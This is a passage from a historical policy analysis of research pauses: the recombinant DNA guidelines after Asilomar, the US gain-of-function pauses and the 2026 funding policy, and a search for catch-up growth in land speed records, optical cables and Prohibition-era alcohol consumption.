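The method also spread quickly between countries. By July 1979, five years after the letter in *Science*, 28 nations had either written their own rules for recombinant DNA research or adopted another country's, including Brazil, Japan, Hungary and the Soviet Union, according to a survey reproduced in the Office of Technology Assessment's *Impacts of Applied Genetics* (1981). Some of these governments may have acted before their scientists had done much, so the list is better evidence of interest than of activity.

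### Companies and investors

Genentech, which Herbert Boyer co-founded in 1976, worked with academic partners to produce human proteins in the bacterium *E. coli*. They made somatostatin, a small hormone, in 1977 and insulin in 1978. The drug company Eli Lilly developed the insulin, and the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved it in 1982. The four years from first production to approval were unusually short compared with the six to eight years that the National Academies volume gives as typical for a new drug.

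Many investors entered the field in 1980. That June the Supreme Court ruled in *Diamond v. Chakrabarty* that inventors could patent living organisms. *Recombinant DNA* (Yih, 1980), an article in the activist magazine *Science for the People*, described the "flurry of publicity and investment" that surrounded the technology by September. Genentech went public in October, and its share price more than doubled on the first day. Congress also passed the Bayh-Dole Act that year, which made it easier for universities to own and license inventions from federally funded research.

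These events came more than four years after NIH issued its guidelines, and they would have attracted money to the field even if biologists had never paused. The growth of the 1980s is therefore hard to attribute to the end of the moratorium.

The NIH guidelines did not apply to companies. On June 2, 1976, three weeks before the guidelines came out, the NIH director, Donald Fredrickson, met with about 30 industry representatives. Some companies were already doing recombinant DNA research, and their representatives hesitated to promise compliance because they wanted to protect trade secrets. In 1977, members of Congress introduced bills to extend the guidelines to everyone. Scientists lobbied hard against the stricter provisions, and by the end of the year the bills had stalled.

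NIH then set up a voluntary scheme for companies, which it completed in January 1980. Patricia King, a lawyer on its advisory committee, called voluntary compliance "the worst of all possible worlds", because the committee appeared to approve projects it had no power to stop. Even so, OTA found no evidence that companies were breaking the rules, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) reported that most of industry was complying. Companies had good reasons to comply, since a court would probably have treated the guidelines as the standard of care in a lawsuit over an accident, and an obvious breach could have revived the bills in Congress.

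The ban on growing more than 10 liters of a culture was the limit that mattered most to companies, because drugs can't be manufactured at that scale. NIH's committee began reviewing applications for exceptions in September 1979, and NIH soon approved cultures of up to 750 liters. Companies needed new approval for each further increase, which many in the industry considered a waste of time. Fredrickson was later pleased that the committee had helped prevent delays between the laboratory and the factory.

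### How NIH loosened the guidelines

Scientists presented most of the evidence for loosening NIH's rules in 1977, a year after the agency issued them. Roy Curtiss of the University of Alabama wrote to Fredrickson about his experiments with *E. coli* K-12, the standard laboratory strain, and concluded that using it for recombinant DNA work posed no danger to people. In June, a group of infectious disease experts met in Falmouth, Massachusetts, and found that the feared hazards were unsubstantiated. Other experiments indicated that genes sometimes pass between simple and complex organisms in nature, which made the laboratory method look less novel.

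Opponents of the bills in Congress circulated these findings widely, some in draft, so politicians got the evidence from people who wanted less regulation. The evidence was strongest for K-12, which was used in about 80% of the experiments under the guidelines, and weaker for other organisms. Later experience supplied much of the missing evidence. OTA reported in 1981 that nobody had found any harm from the technique, and Rich made the same point after many more experiments.

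The table gives the main changes, from OTA and the National Academies volume.

| Date | Change | Experiments affected |
|---|---|---|
| June 1976 | local committees and NIH review work before it starts | all permitted experiments |
| December 1978 | lower containment, some exemptions, and less NIH review in advance | almost all |
| January 1980 | lowest containment for most work with K-12, and no registration with NIH | about 80% |
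| November 1980 | no federal registration or review where the guidelines already set the containment level | about 97% of those permitted |
| by about 1985 | exemption from the guidelines | nearly 90% |

By early 1981, scientists could do about 85% of permitted experiments at the lowest levels of both physical and biological containment. In less than five years, NIH had gone from reviewing every experiment in advance to reviewing almost none.

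Some bans remained after 1978, the year the National Academies volume gives for their end. In 1981, OTA still listed six prohibited types of experiment, including cloning the genes for powerful toxins. From December 1978, though, the NIH director could grant exceptions after public notice and advice from the committee. The committee used this route to approve cloning the genetic material of the foot-and-mouth disease virus because the likely benefit to livestock outweighed the risk.

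The December 1978 revision came eighteen months after the Falmouth meeting. The committee had proposed looser rules by September 1977, but the 1976 guidelines contained no clear procedure for changing them. NIH held hearings in December 1977. Joseph Califano, the secretary of health, education and welfare, then published a new draft in July 1978 and ordered another hearing. The final version lowered containment requirements and put members of the public on local safety committees and more non-scientists on the national one.

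Eighteen months is longer than the sixteen NIH took to write the guidelines after Asilomar. The bioethicist LeRoy Walters, who served three terms on the committee, argues in his foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the lack of a procedure for revising the rules may have been a bigger problem than their original strictness. Fredrickson estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his time from 1976 to 1978. By early 1979 Maxine Singer, one of the Asilomar organizers, complained that the committee was coming to resemble a "ponderous" regulatory agency.

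Some of the Asilomar organizers went further in 1980 and 1981 and proposed abolishing the committee and making the guidelines voluntary. NIH kept the committee and the mandatory guidelines but continued to relax the rules, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local institutions.

### Signs of delay

The clearest case of lost time is hepatitis B research, where two European groups gained a head start of about a year while NIH banned cloning of the virus's DNA. European companies could also clone genes in certain bacteria under conditions that the American rules prohibited, and some drug companies fell behind because they had to build safer laboratories. These examples come from OTA, which calls the evidence on American competitiveness "scanty" and had little from the companies themselves.

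The strictest safeguards caused delays because the facilities and organisms they required barely existed. Only a handful of laboratories in the world met the P4 standard, the highest level of physical containment. In June 1978, NIH invited scientists to apply by October to use a small one at Frederick, Maryland (NIH, 1978). By April 1981, nobody had yet produced a host organism that met the highest standard of biological containment. Scientists whose experiments required such a host had to find a P4 laboratory instead, if the rules allowed the substitution, or wait for NIH to lower the requirement.

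Scientists racing to make human insulin worked around such obstacles. Walter Gilbert's group at Harvard wanted to clone the natural human gene, which required P4 containment, so in 1978 it took the work to a military research site at Porton Down in England, where the attempt failed because of contamination with rat DNA. Genentech and its partners instead built their insulin gene from chemicals, so the strict rules for human DNA did not apply. Yi argues that public health concerns, along with the science and commercial interests, helped determine who won the race.

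The rules therefore slowed one group and gave another an advantage. It is not clear that the rules delayed insulin at all, since Genentech succeeded in 1978 anyway. Without them, Genentech might still have chosen chemical synthesis, but a competitor using natural DNA in its own laboratory might have succeeded first.

In the preface to his memoir, Fredrickson writes that the Asilomar rules severely limited experiments and so "paradoxically hobbled determination of the actual risks". Biologists needed evidence about the danger to relax the safeguards, but the safeguards made some of the relevant experiments difficult. This may have prolonged the strict period, although the 1977 findings show that some research on risk was still possible.

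Outdoor experiments, which the 1976 guidelines banned, were delayed much longer than laboratory work. NIH approved three field tests between 1981 and 1983, according to the National Academies volume. The first, of modified corn, never took place because the corn was not ready, and technical problems stopped the second, of tobacco and tomatoes. The third would have used bacteria altered to reduce frost damage to crops. A public interest group, the Foundation on Economic Trends, sued in September 1983, and a federal judge blocked the test. In February 1985 an appeals court ruled that NIH had to prepare an environmental assessment, though not the longer document the group had wanted.

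By then, almost nine years after the guidelines, none of the three approved tests had taken place. The ban explains only part of that delay, since technical problems stopped two of the tests after NIH had approved them. But the successor rules slowed this research far more than the original deferral slowed any work.

At least one scientist took restricted work abroad. In 1980 Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles used recombinant DNA without authorization to treat two patients with an inherited blood disorder, one in Israel and one in Italy. NIH found that he had broken both its guidelines and the federal rules on human subjects, and penalized his grants. Cline's case concerned medical ethics as much as laboratory safety, so it is weak evidence that the containment rules drove research overseas. Scientists who moved abroad could still face oversight. From August 1978,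 Britain required scientists in both companies and universities to notify a national advisory group of proposed experiments.

If scientists ignored the rules, the delay may have been smaller than the written rules suggest. A science writer who spent three months in a university laboratory in 1976 reported that among young researchers "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules". OTA knew of only three violations by 1981, but it admitted others might have gone unreported.

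### Whether the growth was a rebound

Recombinant DNA has no earlier growth rate against which to measure catch-up growth, and rapid growth after the pause proves nothing by itself.

Suppose the number of experiments would have doubled every year without a pause, but instead stayed flat for two years from 1974 before the doubling resumed. By 1984 there would have been 256 times as many experiments as in 1974. That would look like a boom, but it would be only a quarter of the number reached without the pause.

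The deferral was much narrower than a two-year standstill. The post-1976 figures cannot show which of these paths the field followed, but other evidence makes a large rebound unlikely.

Biologists had only a small backlog of experiments, because the general deferral had lasted just seven months and very few laboratories could have done the work it covered. Some projects had waited, but too few to sustain ten years of growth. The Soviet nuclear program, by contrast, had trained staff at established sites and almost three years' worth of designs.

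The timing also doesn't fit a burst. After the nuclear moratorium, the number of tests rose sharply within months and fell again once the laboratories had tested the devices they had. In recombinant DNA, the main rules stayed strict until the end of 1978, investors arrived in large numbers in 1980, and federal spending on biotechnology was still rising in 1987. This looks more like a new method spreading as it became easier and more profitable to use.

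Cell fusion is a rough comparison, because it also combines genes from different species but had neither a pause nor federal oversight. Georges Köhler and César Milstein used it in 1975 to create monoclonal antibodies, identical proteins that each recognize a single target. American regulators approved the first diagnostic test based on them six years later, in 1981. They approved insulin made with recombinant DNA nine years after the first cloning experiments. But diagnostic tests could often use a faster FDA review that was not available for new drugs, which explains some and perhaps all of the difference.

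Walters judges that Asilomar and the NIH committee set research back by two or three years at most. He does not explain how he arrived at this figure, and as a long-serving member of the committee he had a motive to think its caution did little harm. For laboratory work as a whole, his figure is plausible as a maximum, because many experiments were never off limits and the strictest controls lasted less than three years after the guidelines came out.

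If the field did lose a year or two, it made up that time only if biologists later worked faster than they would have without the pause. They had more money and more colleagues after 1980, but they would probably have had those anyway, and perhaps sooner.

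## The gain-of-function pauses and what came back

In January 2012, a group of influenza researchers halted some of their experiments on H5N1 for 60 days, much as biologists had done before Asilomar. This bird flu virus had killed more than half of the few people known to have caught it but did not spread from person to person. Teams led by Ron Fouchier in the Netherlands and Yoshihiro Kawaoka at the University of Wisconsin–Madison had produced versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as stand-ins for people. Work of this kind was central to later American disputes over gain-of-function research. The US government paused funding for it in 2014, began to review it case by case in 2017, and suspended it again in 2025.

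### The H5N1 halt of 2012–2013

The dispute began over whether to publish the ferret results. In late 2011 the National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the U.S. government on research that others could misuse, recommended that *Science* and *Nature* leave out some details. In March 2012 the board reversed itself and voted for full publication of revised versions, unanimously for one paper and 12 to 6 for the other. Epstein (2025) writes in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens* that the controversy revealed that the United States lacked a general policy on research that creates or enhances pathogens capable of causing a pandemic.

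Fouchier, Kawaoka and 37 colleagues announced the 60-day halt while the board was still deliberating. They promised not to do research that would make H5N1 more transmissible in mammals or experiment with the live viruses that already spread between ferrets. Other H5N1 research could continue. The signers extended the halt when the 60 days ran out. Almost eight months later, three leading flu researchers called for work to resume, arguing that some countries had met the conditions and others were close.

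The halt formally ended on January 23, 2013, with a letter from 40 scientists in *Science* and *Nature*. *Research moratorium on modified H5N1 viruses ends* (2013), from the University of Minnesota's infectious disease center, CIDRAP, reported that they supported resuming the work only in countries that had dealt with the safety issues. The United States was not yet one of them. WGBH's *Scientists put an end to moratorium on bird flu research* (2013) reported that Kawaoka could not restart because the government was still writing its rules. Fouchier also received American money.

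The U.S. health department issued those rules on February 21, 2013, so the restart lag for work with American funding was at least 29 days. Officials above the level of the funding agency now had to review any proposal expected to make H5N1 spread through the air between mammals. They could approve it only if it met seven criteria, including that the virus could arise through natural evolution and that no safer method could answer the same question. In August the department extended the rules to H7N9, another bird flu virus, which had begun killing people in China that year.

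At least two projects on how bird flu spreads passed NIH's scientific review in 2013 and received funding, according to *Research Reviewed Under the HHS P3CO Framework*, a record kept by the health department's preparedness office, ASPR. One concerned H7N9, so the field had moved on to a new virus within a year of the halt. It is unknown whether the field was larger than before, because there is no matching count of projects from before 2012.

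### Laboratory accidents and the 2014 pause

Three accidents in 2014 reopened the argument. Federal laboratories shipped live anthrax bacteria that should have been inactivated. Staff found vials of smallpox virus that the government should have removed or destroyed 35 years earlier. Laboratory workers contaminated samples of a mild bird flu virus with H5N1. None of the accidents involved an enhanced virus, but they happened at NIH and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, whose safety procedures should have been among the best in the country.

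Scientists split into two camps. The Cambridge Working Group wanted to curtail the creation of potential pandemic pathogens until there was a credible, quantitative assessment of the risks. Scientists for Science, whose members included Fouchier and Kawaoka, argued that researchers could do such work safely and that its risks and benefits were hard to assess because results are often unexpected.

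The White House responded to the accidents with the funding pause of October 17, 2014, which let most studies of natural influenza, SARS and MERS viruses continue. Newsday's *White House halts funding for flu virus experiments* reported that officials also asked researchers without federal money to pause voluntarily. Kawaoka said he would not start new projects and would ask NIH about experiments already under way, according to NPR's *U.S. temporarily halts funding for controversial virus research* (2014).

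The government spent about half of the pause assessing the research and the other half writing rules. It held two public symposia and commissioned a risk and benefit analysis from Gryphon Scientific, which delivered it in April 2016. The NSABB made its recommendations that May, 19 months into the pause. The White House published guidance for all departments on January 9, 2017, and the health department took another eleven months to turn it into a working review process. This second stage showed little sign of urgency, although the NIH, which funded the research, wanted it to continue. The Scientist's *Moratorium on Gain-of-Function Research* reported that when the pause began, the NIH director, Francis Collins, defended such studies as a way to assess which viruses might cause a pandemic.

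### How many projects stopped

Published counts of the affected projects differ. The Congressional Research Service reports 18 projects and contracts, seven of which later received exemptions. Another common count is 21 projects and ten exemptions. Both leave eleven projects under the pause. Officials most likely found three more projects after the first count and exempted all three. The two counts therefore imply different sizes for the field before the pause, but the same amount of stopped work.

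The pause stopped only certain experiments. The two bird flu projects funded in 2013 both fell under it, but their scientists kept their awards and NIH redirected the money to other research. Laboratories in this position could still pay their staff, so they probably retained much of their capacity, as did the Nevada crews who worked on rocket reactors during the nuclear moratorium.

### Review under P3CO

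The pause ended for the health department on December 19, 2017, when its new review process, P3CO (potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight), took effect. A proposal first goes through ordinary scientific review. If NIH then expects the work to create, transfer or use an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen, it refers the proposal to a committee from across the department. The committee considers eight criteria, including whether the pathogen is a credible source of a future pandemic and whether a safer method would do. It can accept the work, reject it or ask for changes. NIH can't fund rejected work and may still decline to fund work the committee accepts.

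P3CO covers more pathogens than the pause did but has a stricter test for danger. The 2014 pause applied to work that might make an influenza, SARS or MERS virus either more harmful or more transmissible in mammals. P3CO applies to work on any organism, but only if the result is likely both to spread widely among people and to make them seriously ill. P3CO exempts work on disease surveillance and vaccine production. The NSABB had expected such work to need review only rarely, but it did not propose a blanket exemption.

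No other department set up an equivalent process, so the 2014 pause technically stayed in force for the rest of the government, as Epstein points out. This probably had little practical effect, because the Congressional Research Service found no other federal agency that had reported funding gain-of-function research.

The health department reviewed four projects under P3CO. The table is based on ASPR's record.

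| Referred | Project | Decision on the enhanced-pathogen work | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | airborne transmission of H7N9 viruses | accepted with changes | NIH released funds in 2019; support has ended |
| 2018 | transmissibility of bird flu viruses in mammals | accepted with changes | NIH released funds in 2019; support ended in August 2020 |
| 2019 | a network of influenza research centers | rejected | NIH funded the rest of the project until March 2021 |
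| 2024 | not made public | rejected | NIH funded none of it |

In 2022, the Congressional Research Service gave a different account of the 2019 project, saying that the department approved it with extra safeguards and that it later switched to other methods. ASPR's record is more reliable because ASPR coordinates the reviews. In both accounts, the enhanced-pathogen work did not go ahead.

### The restart lag

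The restart came between 12 and a little over 24 months after December 19, 2017. The exact lag is uncertain because ASPR gives only the year in which NIH released the money. Even 12 months is far longer than the lag after the H5N1 halt or the sixteen days the United States needed to resume underground nuclear testing.

The delay came mostly from procedure. For each project, NIH had to prepare a risk and benefit analysis and a safety plan, refer the project to the committee, wait for its response, and write its changes into the terms of the award. Lost capacity does not explain the delay well, because scientific reviewers had approved both projects in 2013 and the laboratories still had their awards. The two laboratories could not use federal money for this work for four to five years, although the pause itself lasted a little over three.

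### Whether the work came back smaller

Of the eleven projects that stayed under the pause, only two reappear in the record of reviews. From December 2017 to the end of 2024, the department reviewed four projects, about one every 21 months, and accepted only two. Comparing those four reviews directly with the 18 paused projects would be misleading, because the reviews accumulated over seven years while the 18 projects were all active at once. If a typical award lasts five years, 18 active projects correspond to three or four new ones a year, so projects entered review at about one sixth of the rate at which new projects had started before the pause.

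But the number of reviews may be a poor measure of how much research was done. Critics such as Richard Ebright, a molecular biologist at Rutgers University, say NIH sent far too few projects for review. If so, much of the apparent decline reflects which pathogens officials chose to call enhanced.

The change of definition alone would have removed some projects from the count. A project that made a virus more harmful to mammals could fall under the 2014 pause but not under P3CO if the virus had no prospect of spreading widely among people. NIH could resume the project without a review. Some of the nine projects missing from ASPR's record may have resumed this way, while others may have ended or changed direction during the three-year pause.

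Epstein supports the critics on one point, writing that the small number of reviews surprised people who had helped write the policy. He cites a survey in which Gillum and colleagues asked biosafety professionals whether their institutions did research that "may generate" enhanced potential pandemic pathogens. Of 361 who answered, 63 said yes. Several may have worked at the same institution, but Epstein thinks the answers point to dozens of institutions. Either many respondents misunderstood the definition or most relevant research was escaping review, and he finds neither reassuring.

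The survey is weak evidence of how much research escaped review, because respondents had to interpret a technical definition that senior officials disputed in public, and biosafety workers have reason to answer cautiously. But it does show that the people responsible for spotting such work did not share NIH's understanding of the term.

The best-known disputed case concerned bat coronavirus research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology, which NIH helped to fund. NIH decided that neither the 2014 pause nor P3CO applied but, as a precaution, required the scientists to stop and report back if a modified virus grew much better than the original. At a 2021 hearing, Senator Rand Paul and Anthony Fauci, then head of NIH's infectious disease institute, argued about whether this was gain-of-function research. According to Epstein, they disagreed because Paul meant any work that made a virus more dangerous,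 while Fauci meant work that required a P3CO review. Epstein thinks NIH was entitled to its decision because the wording left room for judgment. That also makes the number of reviews an unreliable measure.

*High Risk Research* (2026), a report by Congress's auditor, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), found that from December 2017 to June 2024 NIH supported about 200 to 300 proposals and projects a year involving organisms and toxins listed as especially dangerous. NIH referred three projects for P3CO review in that period, and four in all. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the list includes organisms such as the anthrax bacterium, and most research on them does not make anything more transmissible. GAO's figures show how large the surrounding field was and how few of its projects reached the highest level of review, but not how many should have.

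More seriously, the auditors found that by December 2025 the health department had not followed GAO's 2023 advice to adopt standard terms for identifying projects that need review. Referrals therefore still depended on how NIH staff read the definition. Much of the information that could settle the dispute also remains private. In December 2024, agencies reported to the White House on the risks they had identified in a wider class of research open to misuse, but they did not publish the results. GAO recommended that they release more, and the department neither agreed nor disagreed.

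Scientists could also avoid review by changing their plans. When a committee at NIH's infectious disease institute decides that a proposal needs a department-level review, the applicants may proceed with the review, change or remove the relevant work, or submit a new proposal. Applicants who expected a long wait and a possible refusal had good reason to remove the work. The Congressional Research Service found no public data on how many projects scientists withdrew after referral. Changes made before referral would not appear in ASPR's record.

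The low count could mean that NIH read the definition too narrowly, so more of the research came back than was recorded. It could also mean that scientists dropped experiments to avoid review, in which case the rules caused a real decline. Both probably happened, and it is impossible to tell from the public data which mattered more.

The comparison is clearer for the two bird flu projects, which fell under both the pause and P3CO. NIH funded them before the pause and again from 2019. By the time the government suspended such work again in 2025, funding for both had ended, and the committee had rejected the only two later proposals. This research returned to about its earlier size for a year or two and then stopped, at least among projects that NIH recognized as enhanced-pathogen research.

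Virologists have described delays, abandoned projects and colleagues who left the field during the pause. These accounts are plausible, since a young researcher could hardly wait four years for permission to do a central experiment, but they include no numbers. People who leave tend not to appear in project records, so a count of grants would miss them.

Interest in the research may have been limited for other reasons too. Seven of the eight experts GAO interviewed said such work had advanced knowledge of pathogens, but the experts split evenly on whether it had helped produce vaccines and treatments for particular viruses. A funder weighing these disputed benefits against a small chance of a catastrophic accident might approve few projects, even if it could review them quickly.

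### Publications before and after

Counting scientific papers would avoid relying on what NIH chose to refer, but there appears to be no such study of the 2014 pause, for the United States or any other country. The nearest equivalent concerns earlier American rules on who may hold dangerous organisms, which the government tightened after the 2001 anthrax attacks. The review *Pathogen Security* summarizes a study by Dias and colleagues that compared papers on anthrax and Ebola with papers on *Klebsiella pneumoniae*, a bacterium the rules did not cover.

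| Organism | Papers per million dollars before 2002 | After 2002 | Rise in cost per paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthrax bacterium | 17 | 3 | 5.7 times |
| Ebola virus | 14 | 6 | 2.3 times |
| *Klebsiella* (not regulated) | 26 | 17 | 1.5 times |

The yearly number of papers on anthrax and Ebola rose markedly after the rules took effect, because funding rose too. The cost per paper also rose, by about 3.7 times for anthrax and 1.5 times for Ebola after dividing by the change for *Klebsiella*, an unregulated bacterium. Not all of this increase can be attributed to the rules, because the study did not adjust for changes in the type of research or in other costs. Still, it shows that a field can grow under tighter rules if the government wants the work enough to pay for it. After 2017, by contrast, the health department rejected half of the projects that came up for review.

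Publication counts would also be hard to interpret. GAO counts a coronavirus study that appeared in 2015, during the pause, as gain-of-function research of concern. Papers often appear long after the experiments, and some projects had exemptions, so the number of papers published in a year might not reflect how much work was done that year. A study would also need to decide which papers count as gain-of-function research, and NIH and its critics disagree about that.

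Foreign research is even harder to measure. The American pause covered some foreign laboratories because they depended on American grants. Laboratories funded by their own governments or private donors received only a request to stop, and P3CO never applied to them. Some of the paused research may therefore have moved abroad, but no figures are available to test this.

### The 2025 order

In May 2024 the White House issued a broader policy to replace the 2017 guidance behind P3CO. Epstein criticized it for dropping the requirement that an enhanced pathogen be a credible source of a future pandemic. On May 5, 2025, President Donald Trump ordered officials to write a new policy and to suspend federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research" in the meantime. NIH (2025) announced on June 18 that it would end support for this research in countries of concern, such as China, and in countries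 without adequate oversight, and would suspend support for the rest.

The suspension covered much more than bird flu research. NIH halted more than 40 awards, and at least 22 of them concerned tuberculosis, according to Treatment Action Group, which campaigns for research on tuberculosis and HIV. Tuberculosis is a serious disease, but it spreads slowly and doctors can usually treat it. In a letter to the White House, Matthew Memoli, NIH's principal deputy director, listed another 172 awards for possible suspension.

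Staff at the infectious disease institute identified projects that might fit the order's definition, then removed those they judged did not fit. NIH called this assessment inappropriate in a statement reproduced in OncoDaily's *The Full List of Potential dGOF Projects was Ordered for Pause*, and Memoli ordered the staff to submit the full list for a temporary pause. Critics had accused NIH staff of sending too few projects for review under P3CO, but this time NIH leadership paused every project that might qualify, including some that its own specialists had cleared.

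Scientific societies protested in a letter organized by ASM, formerly the American Society for Microbiology, that the halted work included research "long recognized as essential to public health". Critics of gain-of-function research were unhappy that the government had not done more. Reason (2025), a libertarian magazine, reported in September that the administration had missed its deadlines for new restrictions and that NIH still seemed to be funding risky work on viruses. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who had reviewed draft policies as an NIH contractor, called the delay "very disappointing".

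The new policy finally came out on July 20, 2026, more than fourteen months after the order. The table compares the three halts.

| | H5N1 halt | Funding pause | 2025 suspension |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imposed by | the scientists | the White House | the president |
| Planned length | 60 days | until the government adopted a new policy | until a new policy took effect |
| Actual length | 12 months | 38 months | apparently still in force after 17 months |
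| Known projects stopped | no count | 11 after exemptions | more than 40 |
| Restart lag | 29 days or more with U.S. funding | 12 to 24 months | no restart yet |

### The 2026 policy

The *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) bars federal agencies from funding dangerous gain-of-function research. Research meets the definition if it could cause serious harm to society and either seeks one of seven outcomes or carries a substantial risk of producing one. The outcomes include making an organism more harmful, more transmissible or harder to treat, and recreating an extinct one. A single government-wide body reviews research that might qualify to check that it does not meet the definition. Purely computational research is exempt unless it involves a country, institution or person on the government's list of concern.

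The P3CO committee could accept enhanced-pathogen work if the benefits justified the risks, and it did so twice. The new reviewers can accept a project only if they conclude that it is not dangerous gain-of-function research at all, and applicants must submit a plan for altering their experiments to keep them out of that category. A footnote still allows reviewers to weigh the benefits of research that contributes to vaccines and treatments, but projects like the two from 2019 would probably not get federal money.

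The policy also responds to the complaint that too few projects reached review. Scientists must declare in writing whether their work might qualify, and their institutions must certify the declaration. The review body may audit up to a quarter of the negative declarations each year. Scientists and institutions that break the rules can lose federal funding for up to five years. The review body must also publish a yearly report of its recommendations, which should provide better data for later comparisons than the ASPR record does. The new data will not be comparable with the P3CO figures, because the definition now includes organisms that threaten only animals or crops.

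Scientists have objected mainly to the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long supported tighter controls, said the possible interpretations range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. Gigi Gronvall, an immunologist at Johns Hopkins University, thinks the policy is meant to discourage all research on infectious disease, according to *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026) on the Chinese news site Huxiu. ASM's chief strategy officer, Allen Segal, told CIDRAP that the country should invest in safe facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful research.

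The government can enforce the ban only through its own funding. Stopping privately funded work would require new legislation, according to a footnote in the policy. Institutions that receive any federal life sciences funding must report privately funded work of this kind once a year, but companies and laboratories without such funding are only strongly encouraged to follow the rules.

The suspended projects did not restart when the policy came out. NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice dated July 28, states that they will stay paused until the agency has issued detailed guidance and the review body is in place. The review body was due by October 18 and the guidance by November 17. Huxiu reported in September that 40 projects were still on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis, along with some antibody research.

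By early December 2026 there was no public sign that NIH had issued the guidance. Many of the tuberculosis projects could return once NIH issues it, since they seem unlikely to meet the definition of dangerous research, but they must first pass through the new system. Institutions have until January 16, 2027 to set up the committees that screen projects before federal reviewers, who aim to finish within 90 days. An institution that set up its committee at the deadline could therefore wait until mid-April 2027 for a recommendation, almost two years after the suspension began.

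## The search for catch-up growth in other technologies

The nuclear and biological halts are too few to show how often a technology catches up after an interruption. In December 2023 Jeffrey Heninger, a researcher at AI Impacts, searched much more widely for technologies that had shown overhang, the unused potential that can build up during a halt, and found no good example.

### What Heninger looked for

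Heninger defined an input loosely to include as many cases as possible. An input could be engines for vehicles, steel for large structures or a society's general industrial capacity. Progress could mean lower cost, higher output or better performance on a measure specific to the technology.

He drew on two collections of data. The Performance Curve Database, from the Santa Fe Institute, has 135 entries, most of which give a technology's average cost and the quantity produced over time. AI Impacts had written 21 case studies for an earlier project on sudden jumps in progress, and most of these track only the best performance achieved to date. Altogether he looked at several hundred graphs.

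He looked for graphs that showed a clear upward trend, then a pause, then rapid growth back to the old trend, and he investigated the causes of each one he found. He counted a case only if something outside the technology, such as a war or a regulation, had caused the pause and better inputs had driven the recovery. Separately, he tried to think of technologies that governments had banned and later fully allowed again.

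No case met all the conditions. Many graphs had no clear trend, and many showed a pause followed by growth at the old rate or slower. Sudden jumps were uncommon and more often followed accelerating growth than a pause. Only one case combined an outside interruption with faster growth afterwards.

### Land speed records

That case was the land speed record, the highest average speed of a vehicle over a measured kilometer or mile. It climbed steadily between the world wars and reached 370 mph in August 1939. Industry then turned to other work during the Second World War. The British driver John Cobb raised the record to 394 mph in 1947, and nobody beat it for sixteen years.

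Meanwhile, engineers had developed jet engines for aircraft. Armed forces had priority for them, and private buyers could not easily get one until after the Boeing 707 airliner entered service in 1958. In 1963 the American driver Craig Breedlove reached 407 mph in a jet-powered car, and by November 1965 he had raised the record to 601 mph in competition with other jet cars. According to AI Impacts' *Historic trends in land speed records*, progress sped up from 1.8 mph a year just before the second jet car to 164 mph a year just after it. AI Impacts took the speeds from Wikipedia and did not verify them.

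The table compares the record with a straight line through the records of 1922 and 1939, which rises by about 13.7 mph a year.

| Year | Record (mph) | Pre-war trend (mph) | Below trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939 | 370 | 370 | – |
| 1947 | 394 | 480 | 18% |
| 1963 | 407 | 697 | 42% |
| 1965 | 601 | 728 | 17% |
| 1970 | 622 | 796 | 22% |
| 1983 | 633 | 972 | 35% |
| 1997 | 763 | 1,164 | 34% |

The jet cars closed more than half of the gap in a little over two years, so this was catch-up growth, but the record never got back to its pre-war trend and fell further behind again after 1965. The trend line also becomes less believable the further it extends, since nobody knows whether pre-war progress would have continued for decades.

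The war ended in 1945, but the land speed record barely moved between then and 1963, so the war explains only part of the pause. The best wheel-driven car reached only 403 mph in 1964, which suggests that the older design was probably close to its limit. If so, much of the pause had a technical cause, and even Heninger's closest case only half qualifies under his own rule.

Racing's governing body, the FIA, also required cars to be powered through their wheels and refused to recognize Breedlove's 1963 record. It accepted jet cars for the overall record only in December 1964, after several had already gone faster, so the rule did little to hold drivers back. A shortage of money may have mattered more. Heninger notes that even the most expensive record cars cost only millions or tens of millions of dollars. If the record had been strategically important, someone might have fitted a jet engine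 years earlier and progress would have been smoother.

### Pauses with technical causes

Optical cables were the closest match to the pattern he was looking for. Their capacity, measured as bandwidth multiplied by distance, grew along a clear trend, paused, and then grew quickly until it was back on the trend, which continued for at least another decade. But nobody had halted the work. Most new generations of cable needed one important design change, while the fourth needed three that worked only together, so it arrived late and brought a larger improvement.

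The collision energy of particle accelerators also rose in waves, from about 1930 to 1945, 1945 to 1970 and 1970 to 2010. Each design gave smaller and smaller gains until physicists found a better one. These recoveries came from solving technical problems, so they are weak evidence of what happens when a government forbids work and then allows it again.

One reader objected that such waves are themselves a kind of overhang, because materials, skills and ideas accumulate until somebody removes the last obstacle. It should not matter, on this view, whether that obstacle is technical or legal. Heninger replied that the two cases can look alike on a graph but have different mechanisms. The distinction is useful for planning a halt because a technical obstacle blocks progress until someone invents a way around it, while a legal one can disappear overnight and leave researchers free to use everything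 that has improved in the meantime.

### Prohibition

The United States banned the manufacture and sale of alcoholic drinks from 1920 to 1933. During those years, other countries kept brewing and distilling, and American industry became much more efficient, so producers might have returned with far lower costs. Heninger could not find comparable cost figures from before and after the ban, and used consumption as a rough substitute. Americans drank less after repeal than before the ban, which does not suggest that alcohol had suddenly become much cheaper.

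His consumption data came from Miron and Zwiebel's *Alcohol Consumption During Prohibition* (1991), which estimated illegal drinking from deaths, mental illness and crime. They found that consumption first fell to about 30% of its pre-Prohibition level, then recovered to 60–70% while the ban was still in force. Consumption just after repeal was almost the same as late in the ban, and it returned to roughly its pre-Prohibition level over the next decade.

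Federal figures in Ohio State University's *U.S. Consumption of Beverage Alcohol* show a slower return, measured in gallons of pure alcohol a year per person of drinking age.

| Period | Gallons per person | Share of 1911–1915 level |
|---|---|---|
| 1911–1915 | 2.56 | 100% |
| 1916–1919 | 1.96 | 77% |
| 1934 | 0.97 | 38% |
| 1937 | 1.59 | 62% |
| 1942 | 1.97 | 77% |
| 1946 | 2.30 | 90% |
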